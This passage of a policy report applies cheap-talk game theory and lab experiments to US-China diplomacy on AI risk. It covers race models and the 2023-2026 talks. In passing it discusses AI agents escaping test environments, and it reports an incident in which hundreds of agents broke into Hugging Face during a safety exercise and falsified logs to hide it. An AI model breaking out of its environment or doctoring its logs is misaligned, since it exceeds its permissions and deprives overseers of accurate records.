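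Spillover is less of an obstacle when two governments compare two ways of losing control of AI. Each government probably has a similar bias on both, so a correlation between the two risks gives the speaker little new reason to lie.

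## Whether people speak and listen as the models say

All the arguments so far assume that speakers and listeners reason as the models require. In Battaglini's construction, for example, the receiver must know which sender to believe about what, and each sender must expect the receiver to get this right. Economists have tested the assumption by paying students to play the games. The experimenter chooses the facts and sets every player's bias, and so can see who lied and who was fooled, which is rarely possible with governments.

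Many earlier experiments used the Crawford and Sobel setting, with one sender and one issue. Vespa and Wilson (2016) summarize the results in *Communication with multiple senders*. As the theory predicts, senders reveal less as their bias grows. But they tell the truth more often than they would if they cared only about money, and receivers believe them too readily. Senders are probably more truthful partly because people dislike lying. Blume and colleagues quote Adam Smith's remark that a breach of truth naturally covers the guilty person with shame. A few honest speakers could help two parties escape babbling, so it matters whether this extra honesty survives when there are more senders and more issues.

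### Two senders and four possible states

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, reduced Battaglini's problem to a small game. The facts have two parts, left or right and up or down, and the four combinations are equally likely. Two senders see the combination, and each recommends one of four matching actions to a receiver, who then chooses. The 492 participants, students at National Taiwan University, each played one of eight versions for 50 rounds, keeping the same role and changing partners at random. They earned about US$28 on average.

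In the main version, the players earn these points when the facts are "left, up":

| Receiver's action | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Neither sender wants what the receiver wants, but in theory the receiver can still choose correctly every time if it believes sender 1 only about left and right, and sender 2 only about up and down. If sender 2 truthfully says "up", sender 1 gets 20 points for saying "left" and 0 for saying "right", so it tells the truth. The same reasoning works for sender 2 and for the other three combinations. With sender 1 alone, the receiver can in theory choose correctly at most half the time. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

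The results come from the last 30 rounds, when players had some experience.

| Version of the game | How often the receiver chose correctly |
|---|---|
| One sender | 39% |
| Two senders | 48% |
| One sender, with payoffs that make honesty safer | 45% |
| Two senders, with payoffs that make honesty safer | 73% |
| Two senders, each allowed to speak on only one issue | 84% |

A second sender helped in both comparisons, but in the main version it helped much less than the theory allows. The shortfall arose where one sender's honesty depended on its trust in the other. When the facts are "left, down", sender 1 gets 20 points if the receiver acts correctly and 60 if the receiver chooses "right, up". If sender 1 says "right" while sender 2 truthfully says "down", the receiver should choose "right, down", which gives sender 1 no points. Honesty is therefore sender 1's best choice only if it is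 at least 69 per cent sure that sender 2 will be honest. In practice, sender 1 recommended its preferred outcome, "right, up", 47 per cent of the time and made the truthful recommendation 26 per cent of the time.

Receivers did little to discourage this. When sender 1 said "right, up" and sender 2 said "left, down", only 52 per cent of receivers combined the two messages as the theory requires, and 33 per cent gave sender 1 what it wanted. Lai and colleagues calculate that sender 1 earned about 21 points on average whether it lied or told the truth. When both senders made the same recommendation, receivers followed it about nine times in ten. In Battaglini's equilibrium, a sender's words about the other sender's issue carry no information, so this agreement should not make receivers more likely to follow a recommendation.

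In the versions with safer payoffs, each sender did best by being honest about its own issue, whatever the other sender said, as long as the receiver listened to each sender on the right issue. In these versions, receivers followed the correct part of each message at least three-quarters of the time, even when the two recommendations contradicted each other completely.

### Limiting each sender to one issue

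Lai and colleagues saw the largest improvement when they restricted what each sender could say, which in theory should make no difference. They kept the payoffs of the main version but allowed sender 1 to say only "left" or "right" and sender 2 to say only "up" or "down". The receiver's success rate rose from 48 to 84 per cent. Where honesty had depended on trust in the other sender, the share of truthful messages rose from roughly 40 per cent to between 79 and 89 per cent. Receivers almost always followed the messages.

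A receiver in the main version could have produced the same result by ignoring half of what each sender said. Evidently receivers find that hard to do, or senders don't expect them to do it. Lai and colleagues suggest that institutions could get more information from biased experts by limiting which issues each may discuss. A government listening to its rival and to an outside evaluator could similarly ask the rival only about the danger of losing control, and the evaluator only about how capable the rival's systems are. But the government could not stop the rival from talking about its strength elsewhere, and the rival's officials would know that.

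### When two reports can't both be true

The three-state game tests what happens when two reports together describe something impossible, a problem that Ambrus and Takahashi raised. Lai and colleagues removed the combination "right, down" and still limited each sender to one issue. If sender 1 says "right" and sender 2 says "down", the receiver knows that someone has lied but not who.

The receiver would have to respond with "left, up" at least four times in five to keep both senders honest, because neither sender gains from that action. But the receiver gets only 20 points from it, whichever sender lied, and would average 25 by believing one sender at random if each is equally likely to have lied. Most receivers did believe one of the senders. After such a contradiction, 43 per cent chose "right, up", 34 per cent chose "left, down" and only 21 per cent chose "left, up". Sender 1 could therefore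 expect about 36 points from falsely saying "right", against 20 for telling the truth.

Senders accordingly told the truth less often in the three-state version. When the facts were "left, down", sender 1's truthful reports fell from 89 per cent in the four-state version to 40 per cent. When the facts were "right, up", sender 2's fell from 79 to 41 per cent, but this fall is not statistically significant because sender 2 stayed honest 90 per cent of the time in one of the four sessions. The share of rounds in which the senders reported truthfully and the receiver acted correctly dropped from 84 to 50 per cent. The receiver acted correctly in 67 per cent of rounds overall, but a guess is more likely to be right with three possible states than with four.

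Removing a combination also links the two issues, because "right" now implies "up". A false "right" from sender 1 can move the receiver's belief about the other issue in the direction sender 1 wants, which is a small case of the spillover that Levy and Razin describe. The false message often worked even though a second sender contradicted it.

Some people told the truth even when they would have earned more by lying. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an earlier draft by Lai, Lim and Wang (2011), explained a similar three-state result by supposing that some senders are honest whatever their incentives. However, their games with one sender didn't produce the usual result of more honesty than theory predicts. Lai and colleagues suspect that a sender who can be truthful about one thing feels less need to be truthful about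 the rest. The same may be true of a diplomat who is candid about one danger and vague about everything else.

### Two senders on two circles

Vespa and Wilson made the receiver's task much harder. Each of their two issues is a circle with 360 possible positions, so the truth is one of 129,600 combinations. They chose circles because a circle has no edge, so no pair of reports can point to something impossible. Two senders see the truth, and each recommends a position on both circles. The receiver sees both recommendations and the size and direction of each sender's bias.

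The 249 participants were students at New York University. In the standard sessions they played 15 rounds, five in each role, then five more in which everyone acted as receiver, using messages sent earlier by other groups. A player earned $20 in a round if the receiver's choice matched the player's ideal point exactly, and $8 less for every 45 degrees between the two, with a minimum of $5. Vespa and Wilson paid each player for two rounds drawn at random.

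They ran three main versions. In theory the receiver can learn the exact truth in all three, because the biases differ only by a rotation and some rounding. The last column below shows how much closer receivers came to the truth than a random guess would in the final five rounds, as a share of the random guess's distance from the truth.

| Sender X's bias (issue 1, issue 2) | Sender Y's bias (issue 1, issue 2) | Distance closed |
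|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39% |

In the first version, each sender has one issue on which it has no reason to lie, and receivers chose the exact truth in 58 of 240 attempts. In the other two versions combined, they did so once in 665 attempts.

Senders behaved much as the theory predicts. Most exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, by about the size of that bias on average. In the first version, sender X added about 48 degrees on the issue where its bias was 60 and almost nothing on the other. Exaggeration of this kind needn't mislead the receiver, who can use the four reported numbers to work out four unknowns, the truth on each issue and the size of each sender's exaggeration.

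Suppose the truth in the third version is 100° on both circles. Sender X, which wants issue 1 lower and issue 2 higher, reports 40° and 160°. Sender Y, which wants both higher, reports 120° and 120°. On issue 2, where the senders have the same bias, X's report is 40° above Y's, so X has exaggerated by 40° more than Y. On issue 1, the receiver should therefore start from the midpoint, 80°, and move half that difference, 20°, towards Y's report, which gives 100°. The two reports on issue 1 are 80° apart, and because the senders have opposite biases on that issue, 80° is the sum of their exaggerations. The average exaggeration is therefore 40°, and subtracting it from the midpoint on issue 2, 140°, gives 100°.

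Vespa and Wilson estimated how much receivers used the gap between the reports on one issue to correct their choice on the other. In the third version the correct adjustment is half the gap, but the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Receivers treated the issues as two separate problems. When the senders were biased in opposite directions, most receivers averaged the two reports, giving more weight to the less biased sender. When both were biased in the same direction, most took the less exaggerated report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the smaller bias. In the example above, a receiver following these rules would choose 80° on issue 1 and 75° on issue 2, missing the truth by 20° and 25°.

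These rules are sensible but limited. Given the messages that senders actually sent in the third version, a receiver that combined the issues properly could have closed 72 per cent of the distance, and one that used the best rules for each issue separately could have closed 59 per cent. Receivers closed 39 per cent. Part of the gap between 39 and 59 per cent comes from the circles. In 28 per cent of their choices in this version, receivers went round the wrong side of the circle when they chose a point between two reports, a mistake with no counterpart in diplomacy.

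The behaviour in the two harder versions is probably not stable either, because a sender gains by exaggerating more when the receiver averages reports. Vespa and Wilson leave open whether talk would eventually become babbling. In one extra treatment they gave receivers 15 final rounds instead of five, which made no substantial difference.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether senders or receivers are at fault. In Lai and colleagues' main version, the trouble starts with senders who gamble on a lie, while Vespa and Wilson find that senders exaggerate predictably and receivers waste the information. Vespa and Wilson had already reached that conclusion in a 2012 working paper, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*. According to its abstract, competing senders provide enough information for nearly full revelation, and receivers can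 use it when they can tell in advance from the senders' biases whom to trust.

Much of the difference comes from how much the receiver has to work out. Lai and colleagues also ran a version in which sender 1 could be trusted only on a combination of the issues, whether the facts were "left, up or right, down" or the other pair. When sender 1 could send only those two messages, receivers still chose correctly 84 per cent of the time. So people can use a combined report if its wording makes clear what it is about. In Vespa and Wilson's experiment with circles, receivers had to work out which combination of the issues each sender could be trusted on, and hardly any did.

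The studies agree that two speakers inform a listener well when each has an issue on which it is plainly trustworthy. In harder cases they identify separate difficulties, and a listening government could face both. Its sources may be trustworthy only about some combination of danger and strength, and their reports may contradict each other.

### Rankings and audiences

The experiments with two senders don't test whether a single speaker is believable when it compares issues. Chung and Harbaugh's work on recommendations, in which listeners discounted advice that pandered to them, comes closer to testing this. Vespa and Wilson say that this work broadly supports the theory of a sender whose wishes don't depend on the facts. But it concerns recommendations of one action over another, so it provides little evidence of how precisely a listener can interpret a long ranking of dangers.

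According to Lai and colleagues, Battaglini and Makarov (2014) tested Farrell and Gibbons's model of public and private talk with two audiences. Vespa and Wilson report that some senders in that experiment were excessively honest, but that senders did respond strategically when they faced more than one audience.

### What students playing for small sums can show about governments

Experiments can test the logic of the models, but in several ways they give talk a better chance of working than diplomacy does. In the games played on circles, receivers could see each sender's bias on the screen. In both studies, senders knew the facts exactly, and players learned the truth at the end of each normal round, so they could tell whether they had been deceived. A government, by contrast, has to estimate its rival's bias, may never learn how close an AI programme came to an accident, and hears from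 people who are themselves unsure how serious the danger is.

Governments also have advantages that students lack. An intelligence service can study a rival for decades, and an analyst with a week to work could do the arithmetic that Vespa and Wilson's receivers failed at, though finding reliable numbers for it would be harder. A large government may still repeat the students' mistake for organisational reasons, if a safety institute judges what the rival says about accidents, a trade ministry judges what it says about chips, and nobody compares the two.

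It is unwise to assume that states will be more honest than the models predict just because students often are. A student who lies does so personally, to another student, for a few dollars, whereas an official usually delivers a text that several departments have approved and may see misleading a rival as a duty. On the other hand, the students met changing, anonymous partners, so these experiments don't measure how much a government would give up to protect a reputation for honesty.

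The stakes for governments differ from those in the experiments in kind as well as size. In the three-state game, receivers preferred a gamble worth 25 points on average to a certain 20, and this made lying profitable. A government that feared a catastrophe might well prefer the certain outcome and respond to contradictory reports with an action that is tolerable in every case. If its rivals expected that, they would have less to gain by lying.

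## Whether the danger of losing control can be discussed apart from the race

In an experiment, the experimenter separates the issues, but two governments talking about AI have to separate the danger of losing control from the race themselves. According to the models, they can do this if the speaker wants its rival to be roughly as cautious as the danger warrants, and if what the speaker says about the danger reveals little about its own strength. Researchers who study AI competition disagree about how far either condition holds.

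### An uncontrolled system harms its owner too

An AI system that escapes human control threatens the state that built it along with everyone else, so each state has a reason to want the other to be careful. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this shared danger a public cost in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model of a race to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable work), the cost of a disaster falls on both sides and can exceed the value of winning.

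The wish for a careful rival also appears in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. State 1's expected payoff is

s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning the race, and s₁ and s₂ are the chances that each, if it won, would deploy the technology without disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Losing to a rival that deploys safely is worth 1 − η, where η is "enmity", a measure of how much a state minds losing. Because the second term grows with s₂, even a state that expects to lose wants the winner to be careful.

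But caution also slows the rival down, since in this model every gain in safety costs an equal amount of performance. How much that matters depends on m, the decisiveness of the race, meaning how far a small lead in performance improves a state's chances. The model can therefore show why state 1 wants caution from its rival, although Emery-Xu and colleagues don't use it for this. If the race is even and both states have set s at 1/2, a small increase in the rival's caution is worth

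(1 − η)/2 + mη/8

per unit to state 1. The first part comes from having a safer rival and the second from having a slower one. With m at 6 and enmity at 0.2, they are 0.40 and 0.15, so most of the benefit is protection. With enmity at 0.9, they are 0.05 and 0.68, and 93 per cent of the benefit comes from slowing the rival. The speaker is sincere about the danger in both cases, but in the hostile race its rival has good reason to hear an appeal for caution as a competitive move.

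When enmity is high, the shared interest is weak because defeat is almost as bad as disaster. Roussel and colleagues assume that disaster can be far worse than defeat, which makes the shared interest strong. They also argue that people increasingly see it that way, but much of their evidence comes from experts' open letters and from opinion polls, which don't reveal what a rival's leaders privately fear. In one 2023 survey, for example, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

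There is some practical support for discussing the danger of losing control separately from the race. Brookings (2026), a think tank that has long held unofficial talks on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits their survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". That is the organisers' own judgement, and the talks' survival doesn't show that the participants believed each other.

### How the race gets back into the conversation

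A warning has to be specific to be useful, and specific details reveal something about the speaker's systems. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, describe how this happens in track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens of rival countries. If a participant mentions that a developer has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its systems could have that ability. If a developer suddenly tightens its safeguards, they may conclude that its systems have become much more dangerous. A rival could use such information to attack a weakness or redirect its own spending, or it could act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

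Some people listen to AI safety talks for signs of a rival's direction. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes a former American export control attaché in Beijing who values the talks because they provide "visibility into where China is going".

Disclosing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of deploying safely is its lead in capability divided by the enmity η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 deploys safely half the time, and one ahead by 0.09 a tenth of the time. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge over much of the range they study, and the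 order reverses only when the race is very decisive (above m = 6 in the case they plot).

Their historical examples suggest that accurate information about a rival could either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was behind, although in 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. By 1965 the United States had built over 1,000. An honest account might have slowed that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite showed Washington that the Soviet space programme was further along than it had thought, and President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite project a priority again.

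AI may be closer to the Sputnik case. According to Voice of America, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A frank warning that confirmed this could make both sides less careful.

Restraint also costs the leader and the follower differently. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, expressed as a fraction of top speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each company's profits grow at the rate α with its own progress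 and shrink at the rate β with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk. Pacing is then better for both if the yearly risk from racing, suitably averaged, exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if racing would raise profits by 10 per cent a year and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, the threshold is 5 per cent a year. In a middle range of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each company may race because it expects the other to. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety knowledge, while the company behind keeps racing until it catches up.

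Roussel and colleagues find something similar for states, which they call "Subversion". A frontrunner that fears catastrophe pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a less worrying account of laggards. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

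The form of restraint a government proposes can therefore reveal where it thinks it stands in the race. A freeze at present levels preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling at the leader's present level stops the leader but lets the follower keep training until it catches up. Each side has a reason to claim that the version that suits it is safer.

Shared safety research can also help a rival build better systems. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes the model easier to control and also more useful, including for military purposes. They note that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts. They suggest sharing work with fewer of these side effects, such as methods for keeping several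 AI systems safe when they interact or for detecting when a system behaves abnormally.

### What studies of overlap and leakage have found

In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents on AI policy and corporate governance. They extracted 430 quotations and graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy.

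The finding is less encouraging about discussing loss of control than it sounds. The American documents discuss AI systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade control far more than the Chinese ones do. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the American set relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report version of the study, also leaves out topics that would be too sensitive for a dialogue. This makes sense for planning one, but it removes many of the cases where a shared danger is hardest to separate from the race.

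Scientists from the two countries have gone further than the policy documents. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a joint statement that lists loss of control as a possible catastrophic or existential risk. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. It is too general to reveal anything about any country's systems, which probably made it easier to sign.

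Chinese researchers have also looked for topics outside the military contest. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang sees some consensus on basic principles for military AI but expects more from talks on crime, terrorism and the social effects of AI. In the models' terms, each side's bias on these issues is probably small, and a statement about them gives away little.

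Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write mainly about leakage in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Trager, whose bargaining models appear earlier, is a co-author. For each of four areas of research, they ask whether joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

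Verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system or a data centre, suits cooperation between rivals because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by letting states fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors might still learn how a data centre protects itself, and a rival that helped design the checks might build in a way to cheat them. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also suit cooperation because they mostly record what both sides know.

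Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder. Testing a model for dangerous abilities often requires techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival can use them to improve its own models. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

These ratings are the researchers' reasoned judgements. Neither they nor Guest and Williams measured what a listener actually inferred from a statement, which Levy and Razin's objection depends on. The race still seems to interfere with official talks, which tend to stall on technology restrictions and sanctions, according to an article on the website China-US Focus.

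### Four statements compared

A government's bias and how much it gives away depend on what it says, so this section examines four statements separately. The theorists did not apply their models to these statements, so the predictions are this report's applications of the models, not findings.

| Statement | Gain from misstating it | What it gives away about the race | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
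| "Humans will decide on any nuclear launch" | Small | Almost nothing | Belief, though the listener learns little |
| "One of our AI agents has broken out" | Cover for a deliberate attack | What the agent can do and how weak the safeguards were | Belief about the threat, doubt about the cause |
| "We will pause training above this level" | A decisive lead if the rival pauses | Whether the speaker is ahead or stuck | Disbelief, unless the rival can check or already trusts the speaker |
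| "This AI danger worries us more than that one" | Small if the dangers are alike | Which abilities are improving | Belief, if the dangers are alike |

#### Human control of nuclear launch

No government wants its own weapons launched by mistake, and each wants its rival's weapons under human control, whether or not its own are. A government might still want a machine to retaliate if a surprise attack killed its leaders. But such a machine deters an attack only if the rival knows about it, so the government would have a reason to announce it. A government that automated its forces just to react faster would have more reason to lie about it.

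The other side also learns almost nothing about the race from the promise, because a country with weak AI can make it as easily as one with strong AI. This is close to the earlier case in which the sender has no bias on the danger and the danger is uncorrelated with the sender's strength, so the sender tells the truth. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, advises the two governments to start again with one or two such discrete areas, as they did with nuclear command and control in 2024.

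Nearly every government would make this promise, sincere or not, so it changes a listener's beliefs very little. A government could give more information by disclosing which parts of its warning system use AI and how often they have raised false alarms, but this would also show a rival where the system is weak.

#### Notice of an escaped agent

An AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, could get out of a developer's test environment and into computers abroad. VOA reports that the United States and China plan a channel for such incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

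A notice of this kind contains two claims. The first is that the agent is loose, along with what it is doing and how to recognise it. Both sides want the listener to find and stop the agent, so the speaker has little reason to lie. The listener can also check parts of this claim on its own networks, so it isn't entirely cheap talk.

The other claim is that the escape was an accident. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose would also say this, to avoid retaliation. This is Fearon's problem, since innocent and guilty governments both want the listener to believe it was an accident. ChinaTalk points out that an earlier agreement depended on judging "intent" and that neither side trusts the other to judge it. The listener should act on the technical details and form its own view of the cause.

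The notice also reveals how capable the agent is and how badly its safeguards failed. Guest and Williams observe that it may be hard to discuss safety problems in an unreleased system without revealing something about the system. But if the agent has already entered the rival's networks, the rival can study it there, and the notice adds little. In July 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. A government that stayed silent in such a case would probably not keep the secret for long.

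Reputation may work better here than it does against exaggerated warnings. If a government hides an escape and its rival later traces the agent, the rival has caught it in a lie, and Sartori's penalty for dishonesty applies. But if the agent never leaves the government's own territory, only that government knows about the escape, and a notice would reveal a great deal, so the models predict that it will stay silent. Under Triolo's proposal of an agreed threshold for notification, a notice would reveal less about a government's level of alarm, because the government would be reporting only what the rules required.

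#### A promise to pause training

A simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues shows why this promise is hard to believe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a disaster −C to each side. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster (their figure), and pausing carries none. Suppose also that two equally matched states each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, and that a state that races alone always wins.

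| What the state and its rival do | Payoff | If C is 1 | If C is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| The state pauses alone | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |

A state that puts the cost of disaster at 1 will race whatever its rival does. A state that puts it at 4 will pause if it expects its rival to pause and race if it expects its rival to race. Roussel and colleagues call this second case the "Trust" world and say that diplomatic trust and the signalling of intentions decide its outcome. But a state that puts the cost at 1 also wants its rival to pause, because that raises its own payoff from 0.28 to 0.70. Both kinds of state therefore make the same promise, so the promise doesn't help the rival tell them apart. A listener that puts the cost at 4 should pause only if it already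 thought the speaker at least 63 per cent likely to put it at 4 too.

Talk is still useful when two states are each confident that the other is afraid but unsure which equilibrium to expect, because a promise can settle their expectations on both pausing. Talk is also useful if losing the race becomes less terrible. If a safe loss is worth 0.5, a state that expects its rival to pause will prefer to pause too once it puts the harm from disaster above 0.67, compared with 2.33 when a loss is worth nothing.

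A leader's promise is easier to believe than a follower's. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses out of self-interest when the risk is high enough, while the follower has no such reason to stop before it catches up. But the follower must know that the leader has paused, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain the longer a developer can hide its internal progress. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when companies would each stop if the other did, but can observe each other only imperfectly, the equilibrium becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

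A promise to pause, like the offer of an equal delay, may also suggest that the speaker's own programme is in trouble, which would give the rival a reason to speed up.

#### A ranking of AI dangers

A government that ranks dangers can't exaggerate them all, so Chakraborty and Harbaugh's argument predicts that others will believe the ranking if the government's biases on those dangers are similar. But the ranking also reveals which abilities have alarmed the government. Guest and Williams warn that if participants in a dialogue talk mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, others may conclude that those participants have seen evidence of improved hacking abilities. Others may draw a similar conclusion about a participant who insists that biological weapons designed with AI should come first.

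A small calculation shows how this distorts the ranking. Take two dangers, cyberattacks and AI systems that deceive their testers, each equally likely to have any gravity between 0 and 1, and give the speaker the same bias on both. Without spillover, the speaker ranks cyberattacks first half the time. Now suppose that ranking them first also makes the speaker's hacking tools look better. The speaker would rather hide these tools, so this ranking adds a fixed 0.085 to its loss, in the units of the earlier formulas. It then ranks cyberattacks first only if they are graver by more than 0.3, which happens about one time in four. The listener's estimate of the cyber danger rises from 0.50 to 0.77 when the speaker ranks cyberattacks first and falls to 0.41 when it doesn't.

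A speaker that wanted to show off its hacking tools would gain 0.085 instead, and it would rank cyberattacks first three times in four. The listener's estimate would then rise only to 0.59. To interpret the ranking, the listener needs to know whether its rival prefers to look strong or weak.

Dangers with less military value, such as systems that deceive their testers or resist shutdown, distort the ranking less. But in the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, American documents discussed these dangers far more than Chinese documents did. If that difference reflects what officials have thought about, and not just what they publish, the American government may have a considered ranking to offer while the Chinese government is still working out its own.

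## What the United States and China have told each other about AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have talked to each other about the dangers of AI since November 2023. Their exchanges offer a rough test of the models, but outsiders learn little of what is said in closed meetings, and much of what is known about the early exchanges comes from one American newspaper's interviews.

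### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to a Los Angeles Times report from May 2026, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about setting up an emergency hotline for AI. Xi gave up nothing by saying so and disclosed nothing about Chinese AI. A government that cared little about the danger could have said the same, since a hotline commits nobody to slow down. Even so, Xi's apparent interest seems to have raised American hopes. It led to talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Washington sent a large delegation.

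Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The newspaper doesn't give the four attendees' nationalities, and the former officials it names are American. One of them, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

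Sullivan's remark matters for the models because it changes the direction of the bias. In the running example, the sender wants its rival to be more cautious and is tempted to exaggerate the danger. But a government that is behind is tempted to play the danger down if it expects that admitting alarm will bring a proposal to limit both sides. Washington therefore could not correct for Beijing's bias without knowing which response Beijing expected. If Beijing mainly wanted American companies to slow down, calling the danger academic went against its interest and deserved belief. But if it mainly wanted to avoid limits on its own companies, it would have said the same whatever it believed.

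Sullivan thinks the Chinese really did find loss of control abstract, because they cared more about spreading AI through their economy than about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path.

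### The order of topics in Geneva as a ranking

The account of Geneva doesn't include an explicit Chinese ranking of concerns. But a delegation's time is limited, and time spent on chips can't be spent on runaway AI. By putting export controls first, the Chinese delegation may have told the Americans that the controls worried Beijing more than losing control of AI did, though neither the theorists nor the participants have offered this reading.

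If so, Washington should have learned little from it. Beijing had a stronger reason to press its case on chips than on loss of control, so the Americans should have expected to hear about chips first. As in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's handicapped ranking, hearing the expected order should barely have changed their estimate of the danger, while hearing about loss of control first should have raised it sharply. A Chinese government that was moderately worried about runaway AI might well have behaved the same way in Geneva.

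In Trager's mechanism, a demand is informative because the speaker risks something else by making it. This makes the ranking slightly more credible if Beijing wanted the emergency channel that Xi had favoured at Woodside, because using the meeting to complain about chips put that channel at risk. The two governments didn't return to the idea until 2026. If Beijing had never much wanted the channel, it gave up nothing by complaining.

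### Peru and the change of government

In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what they agreed. A president could make the decision personally and still rely on AI to detect incoming missiles.

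Each side could believe the other's promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches but learned little from it, as with any such promise. Biden and Xi didn't rank their concerns or trade one for another. Sullivan valued the agreement as "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

It had little effect on what came next. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found its view "far more laissez-faire". Levy and Razin had doubted that politicians can bind themselves, partly because they leave office, and the American officials involved left office two months later.

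### The Mythos model and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with what Chow describes as unprecedented abilities to carry out cyberattacks. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, alarm about the model in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel, officials told the Los Angeles Times. The White House had not decided what form the channel should take. At the summit the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details.

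Within about a year and a half, the American government had gone from showing little interest in talks to seeking them. Mythos seems to have caused this change, rather than anything the Chinese said. When both sides can watch the same event, neither needs to take the other's word that a danger exists. Each still has to judge how the other will respond, and on that question suspicion remained. According to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a race that only one side could win.

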